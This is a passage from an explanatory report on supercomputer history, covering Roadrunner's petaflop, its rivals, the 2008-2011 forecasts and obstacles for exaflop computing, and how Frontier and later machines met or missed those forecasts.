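One step took 10.14 seconds. In that time the machine processed 83.1 trillion pairs of atoms at 45 operations per pair, which works out to 369 teraflops, or 28 per cent of peak.

Even the figure of 369 teraflops overstates the useful work, because it includes operations on pairs of atoms that were too far apart to interact. The vector cores are slow at branching, so the program calculated the force for every pair and multiplied the unwanted results by zero. A sphere with the range of the force as its radius fills at most 16 per cent of a block of 27 boxes, so at least five pairs in six contributed nothing to the forces.

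### Why Roadrunner was hard to program

The SPaSM team had first tried a simpler approach. The original program spent about 95 per cent of its time calculating forces, so they moved only that calculation to the PowerXCells, which have 28 times the peak speed of an Opteron core. Speeding up the force calculation alone 28-fold would have made the whole program 12 times faster, but it ran only about twice as fast. One kind of chip was always idle while the other worked. The two kinds also arranged their data differently and stored the bytes of a number in opposite orders, so the program had to reverse the bytes of every number that passed between them.

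The team then rewrote almost the entire program and got a sixfold speed-up. Without tuning, the code ran on the vector cores at half the speed of an Opteron. Swaminarayan and colleagues doubled the speed by using instructions that work on two numbers at once. They gained another factor of four by writing out several passes of the innermost loop by hand, so a core could overlap them.

Programmers also had to manage memory that an ordinary processor manages automatically. A vector core couldn't work directly on data in the PowerXCell's main memory. It had 256 kilobytes of its own, and the program had to schedule every transfer in and out. By Kerbyson's figures, a PowerXCell could read 25.6 gigabytes per second from its main memory, so it had to do 32 operations on each 64-bit number to stay busy. It could receive only 2 gigabytes per second from its Opteron, so it had to do about 410 operations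 on each number that came from there.

Messages between nodes were slow too. A message to a PowerXCell in another node went through the local Opteron, across the network to the other node's Opteron, and then to its destination. Even an empty message took 8.78 microseconds, long enough for a PowerXCell to do 900,000 operations at peak speed.

That delay matters most in programs such as Sweep3D, which models how particles move through a material. The calculation sweeps diagonally across a grid, and a processor can't start until its upstream neighbours have finished. Before Los Alamos chose a machine, Kerbyson's group modelled such a program on a hypothetical computer with 16,384 processors. Adding accelerators with 128 times as many processing elements made the program only about 3.5 times faster, largely because the elements spent so much time waiting.

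Unmodified programs would still run on Roadrunner, but only on its Opterons, which provided 3 per cent of its peak performance. Kerbyson, Pakin and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences from the Roadrunner Petascale Hybrid System*, reported that programs could use the accelerators effectively, but that programmers faced a steep learning curve and had to put in great effort. According to Gray, Los Alamos offered extra money to scientists whose projects it had accepted, so that they could adapt their programs.

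The laboratory switched Roadrunner off on 31 March 2013. It was still the 22nd fastest computer in the world, according to Feldman's *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age*. Feldman thought five years was about an average life for a supercomputer. Montoya Bryan (2013) reported in *End of the line for Roadrunner supercomputer* that Los Alamos had replaced it with a smaller, faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient machine.

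### Three other routes to a petaflop

By November 2008 Cray had built a petaflop machine, Jaguar, from x86 processors, the type found in PCs and most servers. In June HPCwire had thought this infeasible with the x86 processors then on sale, because the machine would need at least 5 megawatts. Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 150,152 Opteron cores and no accelerators. It reached 1.059 petaflops and drew 6.95 megawatts, according to TOP500's *November 2008* (2008). It ranked second because IBM had enlarged Roadrunner slightly, to 1.105 petaflops. Jaguar took first place a year later, after an upgrade to six-core processors. It needed almost three times Roadrunner's power for the same speed, but its users did not have to divide their programs between two kinds of chip.

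China's National University of Defense Technology used graphics chips in its Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin. The machine combined 14,336 Intel Xeon processors with 7,168 Nvidia GPUs, and a Chinese-designed network linked them at about twice the speed of common commercial networks, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*. At four operations per core per cycle, the Xeons supplied about one petaflop of its 4.7-petaflop peak, and the GPUs supplied nearly all the rest. Tianhe-1A was the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 list, and engineers used it for oil exploration and aircraft design.

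Fujitsu and the Japanese research institute RIKEN built the K computer in Kobe. It was the first supercomputer to pass 10 petaflops, and it had no accelerators. Its 88,128 processors had eight cores each and ran at only 2 gigahertz. Each core could do eight operations per cycle, twice as many as a core in Jaguar.

The table gives each machine's results from the list where it first passed a petaflop or, for K, 10 petaflops. The figures for the last two machines come from TOP500's *November 2010* (2010) and *November 2011* (2011).

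| Machine | List | Linpack (teraflops) | Peak (teraflops) | Share of peak | Power (megawatts) | Megaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1,026 | 1,376 | 75% | 2.35 | 437 |
| Jaguar | November 2008 | 1,059 | 1,381 | 77% | 6.95 | 152 |
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2,566 | 4,701 | 55% | 4.04 | 635 |
| K computer | November 2011 | 10,510 | 11,280 | 93% | 12.66 | 830 |

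Tianhe-1A's low share of peak was typical of early GPU machines. Two others in the November 2010 top ten, Nebulae in Shenzhen and TSUBAME 2.0 in Tokyo, reached 43 and 52 per cent. Every top-ten machine without accelerators reached at least 75 per cent. One cause of the GPU machines' lower share was the slow connection between CPU and GPU. The programmers of an earlier version of Tianhe-1A had to overlap data transfers with calculation to hide the delay, as they explained in *Optimizing Linpack Benchmark on GPU-Accelerated Petascale Supercomputer*.

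Supercomputers could also save electricity without accelerators. eWeek's *Nvidia-Powered Tianhe-1A Supercomputer Is World's Fastest* repeated Nvidia's claim that a CPU-only machine of the same speed would draw more than 12 megawatts. That was plausible for the CPUs in Jaguar, which even after its upgrade would have needed about 10 megawatts to match Tianhe-1A. But a year later K, which used only CPUs, ran four times as fast as Tianhe-1A on 12.66 megawatts. At K's efficiency, Tianhe-1A's speed would take about 3 megawatts, less than Tianhe-1A used.

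The supercomputer speed record rose tenfold between Roadrunner in June 2008 and K in November 2011, doubling about every 12 months. Speed per watt less than doubled over that period. The rest of the increase came from using 5.4 times as much power.

### Folding@home

A network of home computers passed a petaflop before any of these machines did. Folding@home, a Stanford University project that simulates how proteins fold into their working shapes, ran on volunteers' PCs, graphics cards and PlayStation 3 consoles. Their combined speed exceeded a petaflop in September 2007, eight months before Roadrunner's, with the consoles contributing most of it.

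Stanford calculated the total by adding up the estimated speeds of machines that had recently returned results. Most of the operations counted were 32-bit, which the console's processor performs about 14 times as fast as 64-bit ones. Roadrunner's petaflop was the measured speed of a single 64-bit calculation on the whole machine.

Folding@home could not have run such a calculation at a useful speed. A message between two homes took perhaps 50 milliseconds, more than 5,000 times as long as one between PowerXCells in different Roadrunner nodes, and home connections could carry far less data. In SPaSM, each block needs the latest positions from neighbouring blocks at every step. If the blocks were spread across consoles in thousands of homes, almost all the consoles would spend most of nearly every step waiting for data, and the calculation would stop whenever someone switched one off.

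The project avoided this problem by running many separate simulations of the same protein. Each volunteer's machine received a small piece of work, spent hours or days on it without contacting any other machine, and sent back the result. Researchers then combined the results statistically. The petaflop was useful for this purpose, and it cost Stanford very little because the volunteers paid for the hardware and electricity. But adding volunteers only allowed the project to run more simulations, not the kind of very large single simulation that Los Alamos needed for its weapons work.

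### Speed on real programs

Some scientific programs ran about as fast as Linpack. On Jaguar, a simulation of superconductors reached 1.352 petaflops and won the 2008 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for the fastest scientific computing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2009) reported that changes to the program's algorithms and software had made it ten times faster. The U.S. Department of Energy counted only two real applications anywhere that had passed a petaflop, both on Jaguar.

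The superconductor program must have done much of its arithmetic at lower precision than FP64. Its 1.352 petaflops is 98 per cent of Jaguar's FP64 peak, and Oak Ridge measured only 1.257 petaflops when every processor did nothing but multiply 64-bit matrices. A year later, a study of magnetic materials reached 1.84 petaflops on the upgraded Jaguar, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL-Led Team Takes Prize for World's Fastest Science App* (2009). That is slightly above the machine's Linpack score.

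A program that won a Gordon Bell Prize for the K computer in 2011 calculated how electrons behave in a silicon wire 20 nanometres thick, with 107,292 atoms. It ran on about two-thirds of the machine and reached 3.08 petaflops, 43.6 per cent of that portion's peak, according to RIKEN's *K computer Research Results Awarded ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2011).

Roadrunner's programs did less well, apart from a simulation of the brain's visual cortex that passed a petaflop in 32-bit arithmetic. SPaSM reached 28 per cent of peak, enough to make it a finalist for the 2008 prize. VPIC, another finalist, simulates plasma, the electrically charged gas in fusion experiments. It reached 0.374 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, about a seventh of the vector cores' peak of 2.7 petaflops at that precision. Plasma programs do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so Bowers, Albright and colleagues designed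 VPIC from the start to move as little data as possible (*Advances in Petascale Kinetic Plasma Simulation with VPIC and Roadrunner*). They used 32-bit numbers partly because these halve the amount of data moved compared with 64-bit numbers.

These programs are a poor guide to everyday use, because specialists had spent months tuning them and the prize judges had picked them for their speed. Kogge gave 5 to 10 per cent of peak as the range for realistic applications, which would be about 70 to 140 teraflops on Roadrunner. His range is a rule of thumb, but it is believable, because experts who rewrote a whole program for Roadrunner got 28 per cent, and a scientist with an older program and less time would probably have got much less.

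Some calculations fell far below Kogge's range. One is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies and is a common step in simulations of turbulence. When a transform is spread over a whole supercomputer, almost every processor must exchange data with almost every other, so the speed depends mainly on the network. By Oak Ridge's own figures, Jaguar reached 2.77 teraflops on a test of this calculation, or 0.2 per cent of its peak. Argonne National Laboratory reached 5.08 teraflops, although its largest computer had less than half of Jaguar's peak.

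## Why was an exaflop expected by 2015 to 2020, and what stood in the way?

Supercomputers had twice become a thousand times faster in little more than a decade. The Cray-2 reached a gigaflop in 1985, ASCI Red a teraflop in 1996 or 1997, depending on whether one counts from its first run at that speed or from its delivery, and Roadrunner a petaflop in 2008. Another thousandfold increase in eleven years would bring an exaflop in 2019. Borkar (2013), of Intel, drew a roadmap in *Exascale Computing* with steps of 12, 11 and 10 years, which puts the exaflop in 2018.

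A panel of 22 specialists, led by Peter Kogge for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made a more careful extrapolation. Richards and Campbell (2010) reprinted the panel's 2008 report in full in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies*. The panel found that among the ten fastest machines on every TOP500 list since 1993, Linpack speeds had grown by 97 per cent a year and peak speeds by 89 per cent. At those rates, a thousandfold increase takes between ten and eleven years. The panel took 2010 as the nominal year of the petaflop, so it projected an exaflop in 2020. Counting from Roadrunner instead gives 2018 or 2019.

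By the report's figures, the number of operations the record machine could do in each clock cycle had grown by only 65 per cent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase from 2008 would take 13.7 years, so an exaflop would come later, in 2022. This slower rate was arguably the better guide because clock speeds had stopped rising.

Cost projections gave similar dates. Simon (2007) of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in *Challenges on the Path to Exaflop/s Computing*, extrapolated from ten years of manufacturers' bids to the laboratory's computing centre. On this trend, a machine with a peak speed of one exaflop would cost about $750 million in 2016 and $180 million in 2019. One that could sustain an exaflop on the centre's ordinary scientific programs would cost $3.7 billion in 2016 and $800 million in 2019. Simon concluded that scientists could not afford exaflop computing until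 2019 unless budgets rose. The peak prices imply that speed per dollar would double about every 18 months. This was optimistic, since speed per dollar for graphics cards doubled about every 2.5 years.

The two best-known dates were goals. DARPA chose 2015 and asked Kogge's panel whether ordinary technical progress would produce an exaflop machine by then, in about half the time the step from teraflop to petaflop had taken. The US Department of Energy chose 2018, and in December 2009 it brought together manufacturers, national laboratories and universities to find out what meeting that date would require. It published the results as *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*.

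Berkeley Lab also had a plan that did not require an exaflop. Simon described a single-purpose computer, later known as Green Flash, that would run a climate model with a grid of about one kilometre on simple processor cores of the kind found in portable devices. With 120,000 chips of 32 cores each, at 2.7 gigaflops per core, it would have had a peak of about 10 petaflops, drawn 3 megawatts and cost $75 million. A machine with the same peak built from AMD's server processors would have needed 179 megawatts. Simon argued that a machine designed around one scientific problem could solve it with far fewer operations per second, so the plan for Green Flash included no date for a general-purpose exaflop machine.

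### Twenty picojoules per operation

DARPA wanted its exaflop in no more than 500 racks and 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. The panel, which largely ignored cost, chose 20 megawatts because it was somewhat above what the largest machines of the day used, while a much higher limit would have restricted exaflop computers to a few special defence sites. The U.S. Department of Energy adopted the same limit for a financial reason. It put electricity at $1 million per megawatt, roughly the price of a year's supply at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 20-megawatt machine would use $20 million of electricity a year, and some projections for an exaflop exceeded 100 megawatts.

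A watt is one joule per second, so the limit sets an energy budget for each operation:

20,000,000 joules per second ÷ 10^18 operations per second = 20 × 10^-12 joules per operation

That is 20 picojoules. The conversion is easy to remember, because at one exaflop every picojoule per operation adds one megawatt.

Roadrunner, which was very efficient for 2008, used about 2,290 picojoules per operation on Linpack, 114 times the budget. On the panel's trend line for the leading machines, operations per joule rose by 44 per cent a year. Starting from Roadrunner's efficiency, that rate would give a 13-fold improvement by 2015 and the required 114-fold improvement only in 2021.

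### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Better arithmetic circuits could not close this gap. Kogge wrote that an operation took about 70 picojoules when the panel met, and that engineers should be able to cut this to between 5 and 10 within a decade. But an operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, and those 192 bits have to move to or from some kind of memory, often several times.

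To send a signal, a circuit has to charge or drain a wire, which takes more energy the longer the wire is. The panel estimated that on a chip of 2013, running at 0.6 volts, sending a 64-bit number one millimetre would take 6.9 picojoules, while the arithmetic could take as little as 10.6 picojoules. Moving a number 1.5 millimetres would therefore take as much energy as the calculation, and the chip would be about 20 millimetres across. Weaker signals could cut the energy used by the wires to about a sixth. Sending the number to a neighbouring chip would take 128 picojoules, six times the whole energy budget. Reading it from an ordinary memory chip of the time took about 3,800 picojoules.

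The distances add up in a large machine. *Exascale Computing*, a set of slides by Kogge (2009), traces a request for one number through 18 steps. The core looks in its own cache, then in a cache elsewhere on the chip. If the number is in neither, the request crosses the chip, goes out through a series of routers and crosses a second processor chip. It then enters one of the memory chips attached to that processor, and the number has to travel back to the core.

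Kogge estimated that a machine of conventional design would use between 1,000 and 10,000 picojoules per operation in 2015, even with better arithmetic circuits. At that rate, an exaflop machine would draw 1 to 10 gigawatts.

The panel also projected how two existing kinds of supercomputer would improve. The first kind, like Jaguar, used fast server processors. Limited to 20 megawatts, such a machine would reach about 20 petaflops in 2015 if the energy needed to move a bit fell as quickly as processors sped up, and about 1 petaflop if that energy stayed the same. The second kind, like IBM's Blue Gene, used many slow, simple cores packed closely together. It would do better, but would not approach an exaflop until after 2020.

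### Dally's design

Dally, who was still at Stanford, worked out a third design largely on his own. He started from scratch and made low energy use the priority. The energy of an operation varies with the square of the voltage, so Dally ran the chips at 0.6 volts instead of the 0.9 volts in the industry's roadmap. This cut the energy of the arithmetic from 29 picojoules to 10.6. It also slowed the clock from 2.8 gigahertz to 1.5, so the machine needed nearly twice as many arithmetic units to reach the same overall speed.

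The parts multiply up as follows:

Chip: 742 cores × 4 units × 1.5 gigahertz = 4.45 teraflops

Board: 12 chips = 53 teraflops

Rack: 32 boards = 1.71 petaflops

Machine: 583 racks = 0.997 exaflops

The next table shows the energy used per operation in the same machine. The first three rows are the panel's figures, and the others are its power estimates divided by the machine's speed.

| Parts included | Picojoules per operation |
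|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | 10.6 |
| + registers, the tiny memories that hold the numbers in use | 16.1 |
| + instructions and the core's own data memory | 23.3 |
| + the rest of the chip, including leakage | 48 |
| + memory chips | 52 |
| + network | 66 |
| + disks | 68 |

The design used more than 20 picojoules per operation before any data left the core. Leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle, accounted for a quarter of the total power, and the arithmetic units for only 17 per cent. The complete machine would draw 67.7 megawatts. A version limited to 20 megawatts would peak at 0.3 exaflops.

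The panel's way of counting operations made this result look worse than it was. Each of Dally's units could do a multiplication and an addition together, which the panel counted as one operation but TOP500 counts as two. By the usual TOP500 count, the machine had a peak of almost two exaflops, so half of it would have been enough for one exaflop, using about 34 megawatts plus a little for the extra number that each pair needs.

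In other ways the estimate was far too optimistic. It left out cooling, error correction in memory and the distribution of the clock signal across each chip. It assumed redesigned memory chips that would use a twentieth of the energy per bit, but memory makers compete mainly on price, and the panel doubted they would make such chips unprompted. It also assumed that programs would fetch only one number from the attached memory for every 50 operations, and one from elsewhere in the machine for every 164. Kogge wrote that real programs fetch more. A later study estimated the machine's power at about 500 megawatts.

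Kogge also worked out how much power an exaflop machine would need without a new design. Blue Waters, a supercomputer that IBM and the University of Illinois were then building, was to deliver 10 petaflops on 15 megawatts. A hundred of them would draw 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a good-sized nuclear power station. A presentation to the HPC User Forum, a group of supercomputer users, cited a 2010 article by Jensen that put the power needs of a conventional exaflop machine at 62.5 megawatts for its processors, 24 for its network and 125 for its memory. In *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, an October 2011 article in Scientific Computing, Dally estimated that a typical machine with ordinary processors used 5 megawatts per petaflop, and he expected improvements in chipmaking to cut that to a quarter.

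| Basis of the estimate | Megawatts for one exaflop |
|---|---|
| DARPA's limit | 20 |
| Dally's design | 68 |
| Jensen's conventional machine | 212 |
| Green Flash, scaled up | 290 |
| Dally's design, according to the later study | 500 |
| Ordinary processors after a fourfold improvement | 1,250 |
| Blue Waters, scaled up | 1,500 |
| Roadrunner, scaled up | 2,290 |

Even excluding the limit, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, mostly because of different assumptions about how far data would have to travel and how much energy moving it would take.

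### Too little memory

Dally's design allowed only 16 gigabytes of memory per chip, or 3.6 petabytes for the whole machine, which is 0.0036 bytes for each operation per second. Leading supercomputers of the time had between 0.1 and 0.5 bytes, and designers traditionally aimed for one. The panel expected a memory chip to hold about a gigabyte in 2015, so every extra petabyte meant another million memory chips, each of which would need power and could fail.

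The panel estimated what this would mean for WRF, a widely used weather model. The machine would have about ten times as much memory as the one that held the WRF speed record, so it could divide the atmosphere into ten times as many cells. Its peak speed per chip would be about a thousand times higher, but each chip could fetch data only about a hundred times faster, and data fetching limits WRF's speed. The program would therefore run at about 2 per cent of peak instead of 20. It would still solve the larger problem between 25 and 100 times faster than existing machines solved the smaller one, depending on network delay. The panel was willing to count solving a problem ten times larger a hundred times faster as a thousandfold gain. By that standard, some useful programs could run well enough despite the shortage, but programs that need a lot of memory for each operation could not.

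Long-term storage was a problem too. Disks held more data each year, but the time they took to find it had hardly changed in decades. Large programs were also opening millions of files in a single run, and the machine had to locate each one before reading it.

### A billion operations at once

Because clock speeds had stopped rising, a faster machine had to do more operations at the same time. Dally's machine had 664 million arithmetic units, and a program had to supply each with a new operation 1.5 billion times a second. Roadrunner could do about 400,000 operations per cycle, and its programmers had already found it hard to supply that many.

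Kogge estimated that a program would in practice need 10 to 100 times more threads than the machine's 166 million cores, so that the cores could work on other threads while some waited for data.

A tiny amount of work that can't run in parallel is enough to spoil the result. Suppose one operation in 100 million has to run alone while every other unit waits. The speed-up over a single unit is then

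1 ÷ (1/100,000,000 + 1/664,000,000) ≈ 87 million

which is 13 per cent of what 664 million units could do. The panel pointed out that programmers had taken about a decade to make efficient use of ten times as many processors, and an exaflop by 2015 would require a thousandfold increase in less time than that. Kogge expected the share of peak speed that ordinary programs reached to fall as a result, so that a machine with a thousand times the flop/s might do only 10 to 100 times as much useful work.

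Thomas Sterling, a computer scientist at Louisiana State University who had also served on the panel, thought a lack of parallelism was a bigger obstacle than power. He told Scientific Computing that even unlimited electricity would not produce an exaflop without enough parallelism. His group was working on software that sends a small piece of the program to the data, which saves time and energy when the data is large.

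### A failure every 39 minutes

The panel assumed that a processor chip would fail once in a million hours, or about 114 years. Dally's machine had 223,872 processor chips, so one would fail every four and a half hours. Adding the routers, disks, memory chips and power supplies brought the time between hardware failures down to 77 minutes. In the panel's experience, hardware caused only about half of all failures, so there would be a failure of some kind every 39 minutes.

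In most large programs of the time, the failure of one node stopped the whole calculation. The machine therefore regularly saved a copy of its memory to disk, called a checkpoint, and restarted from the latest one after a failure. Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each failure. If a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come every 39 minutes, the best interval is about nine minutes. The machine then spends about 11 per cent of its time writing checkpoints and another 11 per cent repeating lost work. This leaves 77 per cent for progress, which matches the panel's figure. With four times as much memory, each checkpoint would take four minutes and the useful share would fall to 52 per cent.

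Flash memory could raise it to 95 per cent or more, because it writes data much faster than disks do. The panel thought flash chips of the time wore out too quickly under repeated writing, and Kogge still saw little promise in them in 2011. The U.S. Department of Energy was more hopeful and expected future machines to have a layer of fast permanent memory between main memory and disk.

The department wanted programs to run for a full day between interruptions. It was considering machines with 100,000 to a million nodes. Processors of the time each failed about once in five years, so a machine with a million of them would have a failure every 2.6 minutes.

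Solving one of these problems tended to make another worse. Lowering the voltage saved energy, but it made transistors more error-prone and slowed the clock, so programs needed more parallelism. Error checking and spare parts consumed power, and extra memory made every checkpoint take longer.

### Kogge's verdict and the case for 2018

In a February 2011 article for a wider audience, Kogge concluded that the practical machine DARPA had hoped for could not be ready by 2015, and that an exaflop "might not be possible anytime in the foreseeable future." Later in the article he was less pessimistic, and expected exaflop computers to take a decade or more of coordinated work on circuits, memory, networks and software. In the meantime, he suggested, many rack-sized machines in different places could together supply an exaflop for problems that split into independent parts, much as Folding@home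 had supplied a petaflop.

Those who still expected an exaflop by 2018 or 2020 mostly accepted the panel's analysis. The Department of Energy agreed that existing methods would not work, and planned to have scientists, programmers and chipmakers design the machine and its programs together. It hoped that sales of the same parts in smaller computers would help pay for their development. DARPA had already funded teams at Intel, Nvidia, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Sandia to design a rack that could sustain a petaflop on 57 kilowatts. Even a thousand such racks would have drawn 57 megawatts, almost three times the original limit.

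Dally thought DARPA's goal for the rack, which works out at 57 picojoules per operation, was achievable. He told Scientific Computing that it broke no physical law, since the arithmetic itself needed far less energy, and that the remaining task was largely to move data less and remove overhead. He expected efficient cores like those of a graphics chip to do most of the computation, while a few conventional cores ran the parts of a program that could not be split up. He also used a looser limit of 50 megawatts, which he said many people regarded as the practical maximum. By his figures, ordinary processors would still miss it by a factor of 25 after the expected improvements in chipmaking, but graphics chips were already three to five times more efficient.

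Their forecasts were therefore only a few years apart. Kogge expected a decade or more of work, which, counted from 2011, would end in 2021 at the earliest, and Dally thought exaflop machines very likely by 2020. Dally was unsure whether the United States would build the first one, because other countries were investing more heavily in computing.

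## When did the exaflop arrive, and how did the projections do?

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first exaflop machine on the TOP500 list in June 2022, fourteen years after Roadrunner. It scored 1.102 exaflops on Linpack. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it from 9,408 nodes, each with one AMD CPU and four AMD GPUs. The record run used 9,248 of the nodes and reached 65.4 per cent of their peak performance, according to The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier*.

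Frontier only just made that list. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2022), the last cabinet arrived in October 2021, and for months afterwards staff repaired hardware by day and ran Linpack by night. The successful run came in May 2022, shortly before the deadline. The pandemic had made some of the machine's 60 million parts scarce, and insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn't Easy* (2022) reported that staff spent hundreds of hours on the phone to suppliers. The shortages probably delayed Frontier by months rather than years, because in 2021 the laboratory still expected an exaflop that autumn.

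China may have reached an exaflop first. The Next Platform repeated rumours that a machine in Wuxi called OceanLight had sustained 1.05 exaflops, and that Tianhe-3, in Tianjin, had also passed one exaflop. Neither centre submitted a score to the TOP500, so there is no official measurement of either machine. If the rumours were right, the exaflop arrived somewhat before Frontier, but still later than the forecast dates of 2015 and 2018.

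### How the dates did

| Projection | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's goal | 2015 | 7 years too early |
| Department of Energy's goal | 2018 | 4 years too early |
| Borkar's roadmap | 2018 | 4 years too early |
| Simon's cost trend (2007) | 2019 | 3 years too early |
| DARPA panel, from growth in Linpack and peak speed | 2020 | 2 years too early |
| Dally (2011) | by 2020 | at least 2 years too early |
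| Kogge (2011), "a decade or more" of work | 2021 or later | right |
| DARPA panel's trend in operations per clock cycle | 2022 | right |
| Simon's bet (2013) | not by November 2019 | right |

The most accurate trend was right partly by luck, because two errors cancelled out. Projecting the growth in operations per cycle puts the exaflop in 2022 only if clock speeds stay the same. Frontier's GPUs run at about 1.7 gigahertz, roughly half the speed of Roadrunner's accelerators, but operations per cycle grew by about 74 per cent a year instead of the projected 65.

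Simon's cost trend was less accurate than its date suggests. It implied that an exaflop of peak speed would cost about $43 million in 2022. Frontier's contract was for $500 million, plus $100 million for development, and the full machine has a peak of about 2 exaflops. Excluding development, that is nearly $250 million per exaflop, almost six times the trend price.

By 2013 Simon had become pessimistic. In *No Exascale for You!*, a TOP500 interview that May, he described a $2,000 bet with Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, that no machine on the TOP500 list would exceed an exaflop by November 2019. He won, but his main reason was wrong. He thought the switch to accelerators and simple cores had been a one-time gain in efficiency, and that there was "no more magic" to come. He said the best machines needed one or two megawatts per petaflop, which would make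 an exaflop unaffordable. Nine years later Frontier needed 0.019 megawatts per petaflop. He also expected a Linpack run at that scale to take five or six days, but Frontier's staff ran theirs overnight.

An exaflop was technically possible in 2018 for anyone willing to pay for the electricity. Kogge and Dally, both members of the DARPA panel, made this point in their retrospective, *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (2022). Summit, which Oak Ridge installed in 2018, used 68 picojoules per operation, the same as Dally's paper design. A version 6.7 times as large would have sustained about an exaflop on 67 megawatts, though it would have filled some 1,700 racks. The Department of Energy missed its date because it chose to wait for more efficient chips rather than build a machine that was so large and used so much power.

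### Under twenty picojoules

Frontier met the target for energy use, which had seemed the hardest limit in 2008. It drew 21.1 megawatts and used 19.1 picojoules per operation, below the target of 20 picojoules. The panel's trend line for efficiency was also close, rising by 44 per cent a year compared with an actual improvement of 41 per cent a year from Roadrunner to Frontier.

The table gives Linpack speed and power. The 2026 figures come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. JUPITER, at Jülich, reached 1.000 exaflops in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) ranking, becoming the first exaflop machine on the list outside the United States.

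| Machine | Exaflops | Megawatts | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 0.001026 | 2.35 | 2,290 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 1.102 | 21.1 | 19.1 |
| Frontier, 2026 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| El Capitan, 2026 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| JUPITER, 2026 | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 |

Exaflop machines can still be inefficient. Aurora, the fifth exaflop machine, uses Intel accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory and draws 38.7 megawatts to run at 1.012 exaflops, or about 38 picojoules per operation.

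GPUs perform more than 99 per cent of Frontier's arithmetic. The panel knew about them in 2008 but didn't seriously consider using them to reach an exaflop. In Dally's design, each core fetched instructions for only four arithmetic units. In Frontier's GPUs, each instruction goes to 64 threads, so fetching it takes less energy per operation. Kogge and Dally listed this among the things the panel had missed, along with the possibility of cooling a 500-watt chip.

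Bigger chips also meant that fewer were needed. Dally's design connected 223,872 processor chips to a network whose switches and links used a good deal of power. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, so it needs far fewer connections.

The other large saving came from stacked memory. Manufacturers pile memory chips on top of one another and mount the stack beside the processor, in the same package. Data then travels millimetres instead of centimetres, over many more wires, so it takes less energy to move and more of it arrives per second. The GPUs in a Frontier node can read 13 terabytes per second from their stacks, 64 times what the node's CPU can read from ordinary memory. Hewlett Packard Enterprise also attached the network directly to the GPUs, so a message no longer has to pass through the CPU as it did in Roadrunner.

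The Department of Energy paid six companies more than $300 million over eight years to make chips more efficient and reliable. Al Geist, a chief technology officer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the programme much of the credit in an account by OLCF, the laboratory's computing facility. It is hard to know how much of the improvement would have come anyway, because gamers and AI companies were also paying for better GPUs. Oak Ridge had already used gaming-derived chips in its 2012 machine, Titan. Geist later told the laboratory that the exaflop had come by "very incremental steps", without the exotic technology the 2008 report had led people to expect.

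### Memory fell short

DARPA's panel had wanted arithmetic speed, memory, storage and data transfer speed all to increase a thousandfold. Frontier fell far short of this. According to Kogge and Dally, it has about three times as much memory as Dally's design, but less than a tenth of Roadrunner's memory for each operation per second.

The main reason was price, which the panel had deliberately left out. Frontier's builders estimated in *Frontier* (2023) that memory accounts for more than a quarter of the machine's cost, and storage for roughly another 15 per cent. They guessed that stacked memory costs three to five times as much as the best ordinary kind.

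Stacked memory has not kept up with arithmetic either. To run at peak speed, Frontier's GPUs have to do about 117 operations on every 64-bit number they fetch, compared with 32 for Roadrunner's accelerators. Programs that do little work on each number have therefore sped up much less than Linpack. HPCG, the benchmark with mostly zero coefficients, needs 8 to 10 bytes of data per operation by Kogge and Dally's estimate, but Frontier's memory can supply only about 0.07. The machine reaches 14 petaflops on HPCG, or 0.7 per cent of its peak.

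### Half a billion threads

The panel had also been right that an exaflop program would need something close to a billion operations in progress at once. Frontier's builders counted one thread for each arithmetic lane in its GPUs:

37,632 GPUs × 220 compute units × 64 threads ≈ 530 million threads

(*Frontier* has "over 500,000", evidently a slip.) Each thread can do two operations per cycle, so the whole machine does about a billion.

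Geist recalled that in 2009 the largest program on record had used about 100,000 parallel tasks, and nobody knew how to write one with a billion. Few people ended up having to, because a programmer can divide the problem among thousands of nodes or GPUs, then write the work for one GPU much as a CUDA programmer would. The GPU's hardware and software spread that work over the threads. This still takes considerable effort, but much less than on Roadrunner, where programmers scheduled every transfer into a vector core's memory by hand.

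### Failures every few hours

Frontier's builders admitted to struggling in only one area, reliability. The panel had calculated that even if parts became ten times more reliable, an exaflop machine would fail about every four hours. Frontier in 2023 was "not much better" than that, although it had far fewer parts than the panel assumed. Memory and power supplies caused many of the failures, as the panel had predicted. The builders hoped eventually to reach 8 to 12 hours between failures.

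Yet Kogge and Dally concluded that reliability had not been a barrier. The reason was flash memory, which the panel had rejected. Every Frontier node has two flash drives. Oak Ridge's records from earlier machines show that nine programs in ten write no more than 15 per cent of the GPU memory in an hour, and the flash drives can save that much in about 20 seconds. With a failure every four hours, the best interval between such checkpoints is about 13 minutes. The machine then loses 5 per cent of its time to saving data and repeating work, whereas Dally's design would have lost 23 per cent.

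### Did scientists get a thousandfold gain?

The Department of Energy gave up on a thousandfold increase in everything because its budget for each machine was $400 million to $600 million. Instead, it wanted real programs to run 50 times faster than on its earlier machines of around 20 petaflops, or to solve problems 50 times larger.

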